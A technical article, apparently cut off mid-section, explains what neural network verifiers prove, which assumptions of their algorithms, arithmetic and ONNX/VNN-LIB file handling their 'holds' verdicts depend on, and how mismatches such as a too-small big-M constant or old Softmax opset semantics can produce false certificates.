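# Stating the assumptions of neural network verifiers and handling unsupported cases safely

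## What a verifier proves and what the proof depends on

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. It reasons about the whole set at once. Testing, which runs the network on individual inputs, usually cannot prove this because the set contains far more inputs than anyone could run, such as every slightly altered version of a photograph.

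The oldest standard benchmark, ACAS Xu, illustrates what people want to prove. Its networks advise an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. Each takes five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and picks one of five advisories. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the properties: if the intruder is straight ahead and closing in, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". The claim covers every combination of measurements that fits this description, including those that no test flight has produced.

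### The verification problem

A verifier treats a network as a function f that takes a list of d numbers and returns a list of K numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds fixed constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The most common choice is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In a classifier, the K outputs are scores, one per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

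A verification problem adds an input set C and a property of the output. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write it as

for every x in C, s(f(x)) > 0,

where s condenses the outputs into one number that is positive exactly when the outputs are acceptable. Take robustness, the property that researchers test most often. C contains every image whose pixels each lie within a small distance ε of the pixels of some original image, and s is the smallest margin by which the correct class outscores any other class. If s(f(x)) stays positive across C, no permitted change to the image can alter the classification. An x in C with s(f(x)) ≤ 0 is a counterexample.

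### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A run ends in one of five verdicts: holds, violated, unknown, timeout or error. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) defines a sound analyser roughly as one whose answer "verified" (holds) implies that the property is true for every input in the set, and whose answer "counterexample" (violated) implies that it is false for at least one. Under this definition, "unknown" implies nothing. A timeout or an error also implies nothing.

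A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold, and complete if it eventually reports every property that holds. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A falsifier is a program that only searches for counterexamples. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a falsifier that answers "holds" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, because a true property has none. It is also unsound, because the search can miss a counterexample that exists. The program then issues a false certificate, the verdict "holds" for a property that is false.

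Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) recall in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, even for networks that use only ReLU and properties made of simple upper and lower bounds. No known complete method is therefore fast on every instance, so many verifiers give up completeness and accept some "unknown" answers. They still need soundness, because without it a verifier could report that a property holds when it doesn't.

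### A worked example

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), y = h1 + h2.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to prove something about a neural network. It replaces each number with an interval that contains all its possible values and passes the intervals through the network.

1. The first neuron receives x, which lies in [−1, 1]. ReLU never decreases when its argument grows, so its values at the two endpoints limit everything in between, and h1 lies in [0, 1].
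2. The second neuron receives −x, which also lies in [−1, 1], so h2 lies in [0, 1] too.
3. Adding the lower limits and then the upper limits puts y in [0, 2].

With these bounds the verifier proves "y is at most 2.5", because the upper bound of 2 is below 2.5. For "y is at most 1.5" it returns "unknown", because 2 is above 1.5, even though the property is true. When x is positive, h2 is zero, and when x is negative, h1 is zero, so y equals the absolute value of x and its true range is [0, 1]. The computed bound is too high because the addition in step 3 allows h1 and h2 to equal 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

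The verifier also returns "unknown" for the false property "y is at most 0.5" if it has only the bounds. An upper bound of 2 may reflect outputs that really occur or imprecision in the method, and the bound alone is not enough to tell which.

Splitting the input set recovers the precision lost in the addition. The first neuron is always zero on [−1, 0] and the second is always zero on [0, 1], and y lies in [0, 1] on both halves. Both halves therefore satisfy "y is at most 1.5", so the whole set does. Complete verifiers repeat such splits, either on the inputs or on whether a given ReLU passes its input through or outputs zero, until every piece is settled. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

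Both calculations are sound because each interval contains every value that the neuron can take. An interval that is too wide leads at worst to an "unknown", but one that is too narrow can produce a false certificate.

### File formats and the annual competition

Verifiers usually read networks from ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) files. An ONNX file stores the network as a graph whose nodes are operators, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and whose edges carry arrays of numbers. The file also specifies which numbered version of the operator definitions it uses, called the operator set version, or opset.

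The property is written separately, in a language called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB query constrains the network's inputs and outputs but does not contain the network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets a verifier work on the same model file that engineers deploy. Version 2.0 of the language also supplies the formal definition that version 1.0 lacked. Queries describe counterexamples, so they state the opposite of the property. To check whether y is at most 1.5 in the example, the user writes a query for an x between −1 and 1 that makes y greater than 1.5. The answer "unsat" means that no such x exists and the property holds, and "sat" means that one exists and the property is violated.

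Most leading tools compete in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each pair of network and property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranks thirteen tools on 3,618 such pairs.

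One of the thirteen, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal baseline that works much as the example did before the split. It searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds (by a tighter method than plain intervals) and answers "unsat" if they prove the property or "unknown" otherwise. In the competition's main track it reported 1,007 violations, not far behind the 1,182 of the winner, α,β-CROWN. A proof has to cover every input rather than find a single violating one, and SuperSimple proved only 544 properties to the winner's 1,982. Running without a graphics processor probably explains part of that gap, but SuperSimple also doesn't split problems into pieces, as the winner does.

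### Why "holds" is harder to check than "violated"

A "violated" verdict normally comes with a counterexample, which anyone who has the network can check. If a verifier reports that x = 1 violates "y is at most 0.5", running the network on x = 1 and getting y = 1 confirms the violation, even if the verifier has bugs. The VNN-COMP organisers run each reported counterexample through ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX models, and check the output against the query.

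In 2026 that check caught invalid counterexamples from a tool called Agate. Its developer attributes them to a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues count 955 of Agate's results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. The errors hurt Agate's ranking, but nobody had to trust the faulty answers because they could be checked.

No comparable check exists for an ordinary "holds". Isac and colleagues noted in 2022 that when a verifier finds no counterexample, its conclusion typically comes without any witness of its correctness. A careful proof and a bug can produce the same output, "unsat". In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) makes the same complaint about the general-purpose logic solvers that many security analyses rely on, where a wrong "unsatisfiable" gives "false assurance exactly where assurance matters". Agreement from a second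 verifier is some evidence that the result is correct. A falsifier's failure to find a counterexample is weaker evidence, since it might miss one that exists.

Proofs of "holds" are hard to keep short partly because the verification problem is NP-complete. In such problems, every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here "yes" means that a counterexample exists, and the counterexample is the certificate. If every "no", meaning that the property holds, also had a short certificate, then NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. Proofs of "holds" may therefore have to be very long in the worst case, and in practice they are. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) counts only a handful of attempts to make network verifiers output checkable proofs, and describes the resulting proofs as extremely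 large. Mandatory proofs of "unsat", the competition's term for "holds", are a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. In the 2026 main track, 1,982 of the winner's 3,164 definite answers (63 per cent) were "unsat", which nobody can confirm by running the network once.

SobolBox, another entrant, is essentially a falsifier. It samples inputs, improves the most promising ones by optimisation and records the range of outputs it has seen. If that range excludes a violation, it answers "unsat". The intervals in the worked example enclosed the true range, but SobolBox's range sits inside it, so the search can miss an output that breaks the property. SobolBox's own description calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", but a user who reads only the results file sees the same "unsat" that a bound-propagation tool would have written.

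An unstated assumption does the most harm when the verifier returns "holds". If a mistaken assumption produces a false counterexample, running the network on that input will usually expose the error, except in borderline cases where rounding decides the outcome. An "unknown" result leaves the property undecided, so it can't mislead anyone. But a false "holds" can go unnoticed in a safety file for years.

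### Where the assumptions enter

Every "holds" is a conditional statement:

if A1 and A2 and … and An, then for every x in C the property holds of f(x).

The A's are conditions such as "the ReLU bounds are correct" or "the verifier interprets the file correctly". If one of them is false, the conditional and the property can both still be true, but the proof no longer gives a reason to believe the property. This is easy to miss because nothing visibly breaks.

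For a set of solver checkers, Philipp states that a certified property holds for the input as the trusted parser reads it, relative to the reviewed specification, and assuming only the components on an explicit list. Network verification needs a longer list. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) identifies hidden conventions about operators, array layouts, preprocessing, floating-point behaviour, graph transformations, accelerated code and certificates from outside tools. Such assumptions enter at five places over the course of a run: the algorithm, the reading of the model and the query, the verifier's arithmetic, the arithmetic of the deployed network, and the code that issues the verdict.

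A verification algorithm gives valid proofs for certain input sets, operators and properties, but it may give wrong results for others. Step 1 of the worked example evaluated ReLU at the endpoints of the interval, which is valid because ReLU never decreases. Suppose someone rewrites the same network with a single absolute-value operator, y = |x|, and the verifier applies the endpoint rule without checking whether it is valid for that operator. Both endpoints give 1, so the verifier concludes that y lies in [1, 1] and reports a proof that y is at least 1, even though the output at x = 0 is 0.

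The proof also depends on how the verifier reads the model and the query. Cordeiro and colleagues write the trained network as f and its ONNX translation as f\*, and note that verifiers actually prove properties of f\*. If the export changed something, or if the verifier interprets an operator differently from the software that runs the model, the proof is about a different function. One example from George and colleagues is padding, the treatment of an image's borders. A certificate computed under the wrong padding convention applies to a different computation from the intended one. The error may not cause a crash, because the array shapes can still match.

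The proof depends on the verifier's arithmetic because most verifiers compute with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. The bounds 0, 1 and 2 in the example are exact in that format, but most weights in a trained network produce bounds that must be rounded. A bound rounded in the wrong direction can exclude a value that the neuron takes.

The machine that runs the deployed network also rounds, and it may add numbers in a different order from the verifier, or in an order that varies from run to run. Szász and colleagues prove that correct bounds on the exact mathematical output need not contain the output that a deployed network produces, so even a verifier that computed with perfect precision could miss the deployed output. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets the person who writes a query state the assumption of real arithmetic by declaring the network's inputs and outputs as "real". That person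 then explicitly permits the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers and accepts that the answer may be unsound for the floating-point version.

Errors can also occur in the code that turns an internal result into a verdict. Philipp describes mutation testing of a checker whose logic had a formal proof of correctness. Mutation testing plants small faults in a program to see whether anything catches them. One fault swapped the calls that end the program after accepting or rejecting a certificate. The altered checker still passed formal verification, but it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. In the repaired design, the function that prints "verified" requires a proof that the result is sound, though the few lines that do the printing must still be trusted.

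## Which input sets, operators and properties each algorithm can handle

The endpoint rule that failed on y = |x| is specific to interval bound propagation, but the same condition makes every algorithm sound. Each algorithm replaces the network with a set of input-output pairs described by intervals, linear inequalities or solver constraints. If this set contains every pair that the network can produce, and no pair in it violates the property, then the property holds. Including pairs that the network can't produce only reduces precision, though a complete algorithm must eventually remove them.

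*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) compares eighteen algorithms in a common notation and includes short implementations in Julia. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the input set is a polytope, a region with flat faces such as a box or a triangle, and that the acceptable outputs form either a polytope or everything outside one.

### Reachability with boxes, zonotopes and star sets

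Reachability algorithms push a set of possible values through the network one layer at a time and check whether the final set lies inside the acceptable outputs. They differ mainly in the shape of the sets they store.

A box stores one interval per neuron. It takes little computation but does not capture how neurons depend on each other, which is why the upper bound in the two-neuron example was too high. MaxSens, one of the surveyed algorithms, compensates by dividing the input set into a grid of small boxes, so the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of inputs.

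A zonotope stores a centre and a list of directions, each multiplied by a weight that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Neurons can share weights, so some of the dependence survives. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies between the parallel lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, so the hidden neurons of that example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), become

h1 = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25a and h2 = −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25b,

with a and b anywhere in [−1, 1]. In the sum, x cancels and y lies in [0, 1], which is exact. The proof is valid because ReLU stays between the two lines over the whole interval. Any other activation function (the nonlinear function that a layer applies) needs lines of its own. Ai2, an early zonotope algorithm, handles piecewise linear functions such as ReLU and max pooling, and its successor DeepZ handles other activations too.

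A star set also puts linear inequalities on the weights, so it can describe any convex polytope. An exact algorithm splits the set wherever a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, and keeps every piece. This makes it complete for ReLU networks, but a layer of k neurons can turn one piece into 2^k. Merging the pieces into one larger set that contains them all keeps the algorithm sound but makes it incomplete.

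### Mixed-integer and SMT encodings

Another approach is to describe the network to a general-purpose solver and ask it for a counterexample. A mixed-integer linear program consists of linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For a neuron z = ReLU(v), the basic encoding in Liu and colleagues uses a variable δ that is 0 or 1 and a large constant m:

z ≥ v, z ≥ 0, z ≤ v + m(1 − δ), z ≤ mδ.

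The constraints force z = v when δ = 1 and z = 0 when δ = 0. The encoding is valid only if m is at least as large as the absolute value of every possible v. For example, if y = ReLU(x) with x between 0 and 2,000 and m is 1,000, the last inequality keeps z at or below 1,000 and the first requires z ≥ x, so the encoding excludes every input above 1,000. The solver then finds no output above 1,500, and the verifier certifies "y is at most 1,500", although x = 2,000 gives y = 2,000.

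NSVerify uses this encoding. MIPVerify replaces m with bounds it computes beforehand for each neuron, so its proof also depends on the rule used to compute those bounds.

SMT solvers decide logical formulas that contain arithmetic. Reluplex and its successor Marabou adapt this approach to networks by branching on whether each ReLU is on or off, without needing a constant m. Mixed-integer and SMT methods are complete if the constraints describe every operator exactly and the solver runs to the end. Linear constraints can only enclose the curve of a smooth function such as the sigmoid, which keeps the method sound but allows spurious counterexamples.

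The solver must also be able to express a violation of the property. With plain linear constraints, the unacceptable outputs have to form one convex polytope. Robustness doesn't fit this directly, because the property fails if any competing class scores higher than the correct one. The verifier has to run one search per competing class or add variables that encode the choice between them.

### Linear bounds, branch and bound, and Lipschitz constants

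Linear bound propagation, the method behind Fast-Lin and CROWN, encloses each activation between two lines and combines the lines across layers. This produces linear functions of the network's input that bound the output from below and above everywhere in the input set. In the two-neuron example, the upper lines are 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5, which add up to 1, so the method proves "y is at most 1.5" without splitting.

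The proof requires a valid interval for every neuron's input, and lines that enclose the activation over that whole interval. The algorithm must also find the minimum of a linear function over the input set, which is easy for a box and for the other standard balls that limit the size of a disturbance.

Branch and bound applies one of these bounding methods to each piece of a split problem. Soundness requires that the pieces together cover the original set and that the bounds on each piece are valid. The method can be complete for ReLU networks because they have finitely many on/off patterns and are linear within each pattern. Smooth activations have no such patterns, so completeness depends on the bounds tightening as the pieces shrink. If the worst output lies exactly on the limit, the splitting may never end.

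A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the output can change. If the margin s at a reference input x0 exceeds L times the largest permitted distance from x0, then s stays positive across the whole set. L must be valid everywhere between x0 and each permitted input. An estimate from sampled gradients is usually too low, because the steepest point may lie between the samples. L must also match the way the input set measures distance. For example, suppose the set limits each input separately and the function is x1 + x2. Moving both inputs by 1 changes the output by 2, so a verifier that used the Euclidean length of the gradient as L, about 1.41, would understate the change. The correct L for this set is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is 2.

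In the table, the three middle columns list what each soundness proof requires.

| Family | Input set | Activations | Output property | Required only for completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (MaxSens) | A box containing all real inputs | Any with a valid interval rule; the endpoint rule needs a non-decreasing function | An acceptable set that contains the final box | Splitting the inputs finely enough |
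| Zonotopes (Ai2, DeepZ) | A zonotope containing all real inputs | Any with a valid enclosure, such as two parallel lines | An acceptable set that contains the final zonotope | Splitting the inputs or neurons |
| Exact polytopes and star sets (ExactReach, NNV) | A polytope | Piecewise linear, or a valid relaxation | An acceptable set that contains every final piece | Exact operators, no merging of pieces |
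| Mixed-integer programs (NSVerify, MIPVerify) | Linear constraints | ReLU and max, with a large enough m or valid neuron bounds | Violations expressible as linear constraints | Exact encoding, solver runs to the end |
| SMT (Reluplex, Marabou, Planet) | Linear constraints | Piecewise linear, or a valid relaxation | Violations expressible as linear constraints | Exact case analysis, solver runs to the end |
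| Linear bounds (Fast-Lin, CROWN) | A set on which the minimum of a linear function is computable | Any with valid lower and upper lines on the neuron's interval | Linear inequalities | Splitting |
| Branch and bound (BaB, α,β-CROWN) | Pieces that cover the whole set | Those the bounding method accepts | Those the bounding method accepts | Bounds that become exact on small pieces |
| Lipschitz bounds (Fast-Lip) | A set within a known distance of x0 | Any with a valid limit on its slope | A margin with a known rate of change | Splitting |

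Individual tools support less than their algorithm family allows. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers and first had to sort the networks by which tools could process them. Of the five tools that ran on CPUs, only Marabou supported max pooling and only VeriNet supported tanh. Such lists go out of date quickly: König lists ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling for α,β-CROWN, while its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues also covers trigonometric functions, recurrent networks and Transformers.

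### The SiLU example

SiLU, also known as swish, is the activation x · sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). On [−2, 0], its endpoint values are about −0.238 and 0. A verifier that uses the endpoint rule takes these as the output bounds and certifies that the output is at least −0.25. This is false, because the output is about −0.278 at x = −1.28.

The slope of SiLU is sigmoid(x) · (1 + x(1 − sigmoid(x))). It is negative to the left of about −1.2785 and positive to the right, so the function falls and then rises. A correct rule for an interval [l, u] needs three cases:

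- If u ≤ −1.279, the function only falls, and the range is [SiLU(u), SiLU(l)].
- If l ≥ −1.278, it only rises, and the range is [SiLU(l), SiLU(u)].
- Otherwise the lower bound is −0.2785 and the upper bound is the larger of the two end values.

The constant −0.2785 lies just below the true minimum of about −0.27846. Using −0.278 instead would exclude the minimum and reintroduce the error on a smaller scale. On [−2, 0] the rule gives [−0.2785, 0]. The verifier can no longer prove that the output is at least −0.25, and running the network at x = −1.28 shows that it violates this property.

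A verifier without a rule for SiLU can still compute a valid bound by treating it as the product x · sigmoid(x). On [−2, 0], the sigmoid lies between 0.119 and 0.5, so the product lies in [−1, 0]. SiLU is in fact at least −0.3 on this interval, but the bound is too loose to prove it. Splitting the interval into 16 equal pieces raises the lower bound to about −0.306, and using 32 pieces raises it to about −0.292, which is enough to prove the property.

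Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, takes a more general approach, noting that other tools focus on piecewise linear or monotone activations. The method splits a function into an increasing part and a decreasing part. For the lower bound, it evaluates the increasing part at the left end of the input interval and the decreasing part at the right end, and for the upper bound it swaps the ends. The slope of SiLU never drops below −0.1, so SiLU(x) can be split into SiLU(x) + 0.1x, which never decreases, and −0.1x. The resulting bounds on [−2, 0] are valid but wide. The lower bound is SiLU(−2) − 0.2 − 0, or about −0.438, and the upper bound is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2.

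The assumption that activations never decrease also affects the gradient bounds that Lipschitz methods use. Liu and colleagues bound the gradient layer by layer with a formula that assumes every activation's slope is zero or positive. If the slope can be as low as −0.1 and the gradient arriving from earlier layers lies between 1 and 2, the formula multiplies −0.1 by 1 and gives a lower bound of −0.1, but the correct lower bound is −0.1 × 2 = −0.2.

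### Stated requirements and printed code

The *Solvers* page of NeuralVerification.jl, the library that accompanies the survey, lists requirements for its algorithms, some of them stricter than those in the survey's summary table. The table gives "Any" as the activation for the MaxSens and Duality methods, but the library requires a monotone function for both. The survey is consistent with this, since Liu and colleagues assume from the start that all activations are "monotone and non-decreasing", but someone who reads only the table will miss that assumption. Even "monotone" is too weak for the endpoint formula as written, because a decreasing function is also monotone and the formula would swap its lower and upper bounds.

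The October 2020 version of the survey includes code that shows which requirements the programs enforce. Ai2's layer function accepts only ReLU layers, so a SiLU layer causes an error. The MaxSens function accepts any activation and evaluates it at the ends of the interval without checking that this gives valid bounds. According to NeuralVerification.jl's *Problem Definitions* page, only ReLU is fully supported throughout the library, but a wrapper can turn any function into an activation. A user who wraps SiLU and selects MaxSens's "tight" option gets the false bound of −0.238.

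With the default option, MaxSens centres its interval on the activation's value at the midpoint. For SiLU on [−2, 0], this gives about [−0.538, 0], which happens to contain the true range. But a sine activation on [0, 2π] is zero at both ends and at the midpoint, so both options give a range of just 0, when the true range is [−1, 1].

Certify, which uses semidefinite programming, has a similar discrepancy. The survey's table requires a differentiable activation, but the library also requires its derivative to lie between 0 and 1. SiLU meets only the first requirement, because its derivative ranges from about −0.1 to 1.1.

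The survey states that NSVerify needs a large enough m and suggests computing it from neuron bounds. NeuralVerification.jl documents a default of 1,000 with the remark that it "should be large enough", but this was too small in the ReLU example with inputs up to 2,000. The printed versions of NSVerify and MIPVerify also return "holds" whenever the solver ends with any status other than "optimal", including when it runs out of time. A proof requires the solver to have established that no solution exists.

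ILP is the most serious mismatch, because here the stated guarantee itself is wrong. The algorithm takes the centre of the input set, fixes every ReLU to its state at that point and searches for the nearest violation in the region where those states apply. If that violation lies outside the input set, the printed code returns "holds". NeuralVerification.jl labels the method sound but not complete, and Liu and colleagues give its restriction to one linear region as the reason for the incompleteness. But ignoring the other regions costs soundness. Consider

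h1 = ReLU(x + 2), h2 = ReLU(−x − 0.5), y = h1 − 2 + 10·h2

for x in [−1, 1], with the property "y is at most 1.5". At the centre, h1 is on and h2 is off. In the region with this pattern y equals x, so the nearest violation is at about x = 1.5, outside the input set, and the code reports that the property holds. At x = −1, y is 4.

Some deviations from an algorithm's assumptions can't cause a false "holds". When the printed code builds a solver model, it adds constraints for ReLU and identity layers but, without warning, adds none for any other activation. The outputs of such a layer can then take any value in the model. Because this includes every value the layer can actually produce, the omission alone can't make the solver miss a real violation, though the solver may report one that doesn't exist.

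The input requirements vary too. One documentation page lists a box as the input for Reluplex, and the other lists a general polytope. In the README that Julia Packages reproduces, the developers warn that Ai2, ExactReach and Duality don't work on high-dimensional inputs such as images, and refer to issue 9 in the project's tracker. ModelVerification.jl, a newer library that builds on the survey, lists zonotopes and star sets as inputs for Ai2 on its *Input-Output Specification* page, while the older library's table lists a polytope. Users therefore have to check the particular implementation, because an algorithm's name is not enough to determine its preconditions. For example, the documentation of JuliaReach describes its implementation of Verisig, a method for sigmoid and tanh networks, as "known to be unsound in some cases".

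### Replacing one set with another

Users often have an input set that the algorithm can't represent. To prove "holds", the replacement must contain every input in the original set.

Suppose a network computes y = x1 + x2 on the triangle of inputs with x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The true range of y is [0, 1]. The smallest box around the triangle allows both inputs to reach 1, so it gives the range [0, 2]. With this box, the verifier can prove "y is at most 2.5" but not "y is at most 1.5", although both are true. If the triangle is instead replaced with a box inside it, where both inputs lie between 0 and 0.4, the range becomes [0, 0.8] and the verifier certifies "y is at most 0.9". This certificate is false for the triangle, which contains the input (1, 0), where y = 1.

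When a solver needs a box and the user supplies a polytope, NeuralVerification.jl automatically makes the safe replacement, a box that encloses the polytope. MIPVerify is complete for boxes, but this conversion can make it incomplete for the original polytope. For example, it may report (1, 1) as a violation of "y is at most 1.5" even though that input lies outside the triangle. Any counterexample found in an enlarged set therefore has to be checked against the original set.

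The safe direction is reversed for the set of acceptable outputs. Proving that y stays in [0, 1] also proves that it stays in [0, 2], so shrinking the acceptable set is safe but enlarging it is not. VNN-LIB queries describe the unacceptable outputs, so enlarging the set in a query is again safe.

When proving a property, a verifier can safely drop conditions joined by "and", but not alternatives joined by "or". If a query defines a violation as y1 > 5 and y2 > 5, dropping one condition enlarges the set of violations, so a proof that no output has y1 > 5 also answers the original query. If the query defines a violation as y1 > 5 or y2 > 5, dropping one alternative removes violations from the search, so the verifier must rule out both before it answers "unsat". Competition queries can also contain alternatives on the input side, such as several separate boxes. The verifier can safely prove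 the property on a single box around them all, but checking only the first box could miss violations in the others.

An "or" in the property causes a loss of precision that is easy to mistake for a violation. Suppose a network outputs y1 = x and y2 = −x for x in [−1, 1], and the property is "y1 ≥ 0 or y2 ≥ 0". The property holds for every x, but neither inequality does. A verifier that tries to prove one inequality for the whole input set must answer "unknown". It can then split the inputs at zero and prove y2 ≥ 0 for x ≤ 0 and y1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ 0.

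Strict inequalities matter because linear solvers work with ≤ and ≥, which include the boundary. If a violation is defined as y > 1.5, the solver can safely search for y ≥ 1.5, though it may report a harmless output of exactly 1.5. Searching for y ≥ 1.501 would miss violations between 1.5 and 1.501. The error is harder to see when the property itself is strict. If a margin s must be positive and s equals x on [0, 1], the only violation is at x = 0. A verifier that searches for s < 0 instead of s ≤ 0 finds nothing and issues a false certificate.

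Liu and colleagues define robustness with a strict inequality, so a tie between two classes counts as a violation. But they then represent the acceptable outputs as a polytope, which by their convention includes its boundary and so accepts ties. NeuralVerification.jl provides a separate type for everything outside a polytope, partly so that users have to decide which side the boundary belongs to.

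Numerical tolerances also change the problem being verified. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small fixed amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one, and the rules could count both answers as correct. The 2026 edition therefore requires the input of every counterexample to satisfy the original constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output meets its constraints only within 0.0001 still earns points, but the organisers no longer use it to penalise a tool that answered "unsat".

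## Reading the model file and the property correctly

The verifier reads the network and the property from files and translates both before the verification algorithm starts. An error in this translation can change what an operator does or shrink the input set, and even a sound algorithm can't correct it.

### From the model file to the verifier's internal network

The first translation happens before the verifier runs, when an exporter converts a network from a training framework such as PyTorch into ONNX. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, studied 200 closed bug reports about the PyTorch and TensorFlow exporters. In a third of the reported failures, the exported model behaved differently from the original. About three quarters of the defects were in the step that replaces the framework's operations with ONNX operators. The replacement isn't always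 one for one. For example, PyTorch's function for finding the maximum of each row becomes two ONNX operators, one for the value and one for its position. Bug reports can't measure how often exports go wrong, but these show that a bad export can produce a file that loads and runs.

The verifier then parses the file into a graph. This step assumes that the parser knows every field that affects the computation, and that the graph obeys the ONNX rules. ONNX's draft security assurance case (2026) warns that loading a model does not run the format's own checker, so a program has to call it separately. The parser also accepts and keeps fields it doesn't recognise, which lets old software open newer files. The draft adds that even a model that passes the check may contain nodes that break the specification. A verifier can therefore load a faulty file without an error and ignore the part it doesn't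 understand.

Next, the verifier looks up its own rule for each operator, assuming that the rule matches the file's definition. *A Tale of Two DL Cities* (2024) tested how deep learning compilers, which turn networks into fast machine code, load models. The bugs it found include one that converted PyTorch's Threshold operator into ReLU. Threshold keeps inputs above a chosen limit and replaces all others with a chosen value, so it equals ReLU only when both settings are zero. If the limit is 0 and the replacement value is 5, an input of −1 gives 5. A verifier with the same bug would compute 0 and could wrongly certify that the output is at most 2 for inputs in [−1, 1].

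The lookup can also pick the wrong edition of the right operator. Suppose an importer keeps its rules for editions 13 and 18 of an operator in a sorted Python list and picks the last one that is not newer than the file's opset. If the file uses opset 9, neither rule qualifies, and code that doesn't check for this case can compute an index of −1. Python treats −1 as the last item in the list, so the importer applies edition 18 without warning.

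Operators have settings, called attributes, which a file may leave out. The importer then fills in a default, assuming that it has looked for the setting in the right place and has the right default for that opset. The first assumption failed in TVM, a widely used compiler, for Squeeze, an operator that removes dimensions of size 1. Before opset 13, the list of dimensions to remove was an attribute, and since then it has been an input. TVM's importer looked only for the input, as OmarAzizi reports in *Preserve ONNX Squeeze axes attribute for opset < 13*, so in older files it found no list and removed every dimension of size 1. For a model that removes only the third dimension of a [1, 3, 1, 4] tensor, the importer produced [3, 4] instead of [1, 3, 4].

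Shape inference, which computes the size of every tensor in the graph, can catch that error because later operators no longer fit. It doesn't help when two interpretations give the same size. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX's description of Add refers to outside software for the details of adding arrays of different shapes. Suppose a model adds the list [10, 20] to a 2 × 2 array of zeros. NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, puts 10 in the first column and 20 in the second. A tool that matches the list to the rows instead puts 10 in the first row and 20 in the second. Both results are 2 × 2, but the top right entry is 20 in NumPy and 10 in the tool. The tool could therefore wrongly certify that this entry is at most 15.

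Many importers then simplify the graph by merging or removing operators. Each simplification must preserve the function on every permitted input. Replacing √(x²) with x, for example, is correct only when x is not negative. On [−1, −0.5], the simplified network's output is always negative, while the original's is at least 0.5. Established software makes such mistakes. *NNSmith* (2022) reported five wrong simplifications of expressions, four in ONNX Runtime and one in TVM. Two weeks of automated testing for *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) found 56 new bugs in the same two programs. Developers had confirmed 42 of them, including 33 in the optimisation passes, although some of these cause crashes rather than wrong outputs. VNN-COMP checks counterexamples with ONNX Runtime, so bugs there can affect its reference for what a network computes.

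Finally, the verifier converts the graph into its internal form, which must represent each operator exactly or by a valid relaxation. CAISAR is a platform that passes one specification to several verifiers. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), its internal format supports a subset of opset 13, and the source code lists the supported operators. ONNX defined 193 operators at the time. A published list lets users check a model before running the program, but the program must also refuse any operator not on the list.

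Most of this evidence comes from exporters and compilers, but verifiers carry out the same steps and can make the same mistakes. A compiler's mistake is more likely to be noticed because people run the compiled model and see its outputs, whereas a verifier may never run its imported network on an ordinary input. A verifier's developers can check for such mistakes by comparing the imported network's outputs with ONNX Runtime's on random inputs. This would expose an error that changes nearly every output, but it could miss one that affects only a small part of the input set.

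### Softmax before and after opset 13

Softmax turns a group of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in the group. ONNX changed which scores form a group at opset 13.

ONNX's *Softmax* reference lists three editions of the operator, which took effect at opsets 1, 11 and 13. The two older editions flatten the tensor into a table and normalise each row. The dimensions before the one given by the "axis" attribute form the table's rows, and the remaining dimensions form its columns. The default axis is 1, counting from 0. Edition 13 normalises along a single dimension, by default the last, without flattening the tensor. daquexian (2020), in *Update softmax family ops behavior to align with other frameworks*, proposed the change to match TensorFlow and PyTorch, and ONNX adopted it in September 2020.

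A tensor of shape [1, 3, 4] contains 12 numbers in three rows of four. The older editions flatten it to [1, 12] by default, so all 12 numbers form one group. Edition 13 treats each row of four as a group. If an importer fills in the old default axis and then applies the new rule, it normalises over the three numbers in each column.

| Reading | Group that adds up to 1 | Each output when all inputs are 0 |
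|---|---|---|
| Opset 12 or earlier, default axis 1 | All 12 numbers | 1/12, about 0.083 |
| Opset 13 or later, default axis −1 | The 4 numbers in each row | 1/4 |
| Old default axis 1 with the new rule | The 3 numbers in each column | 1/3 |

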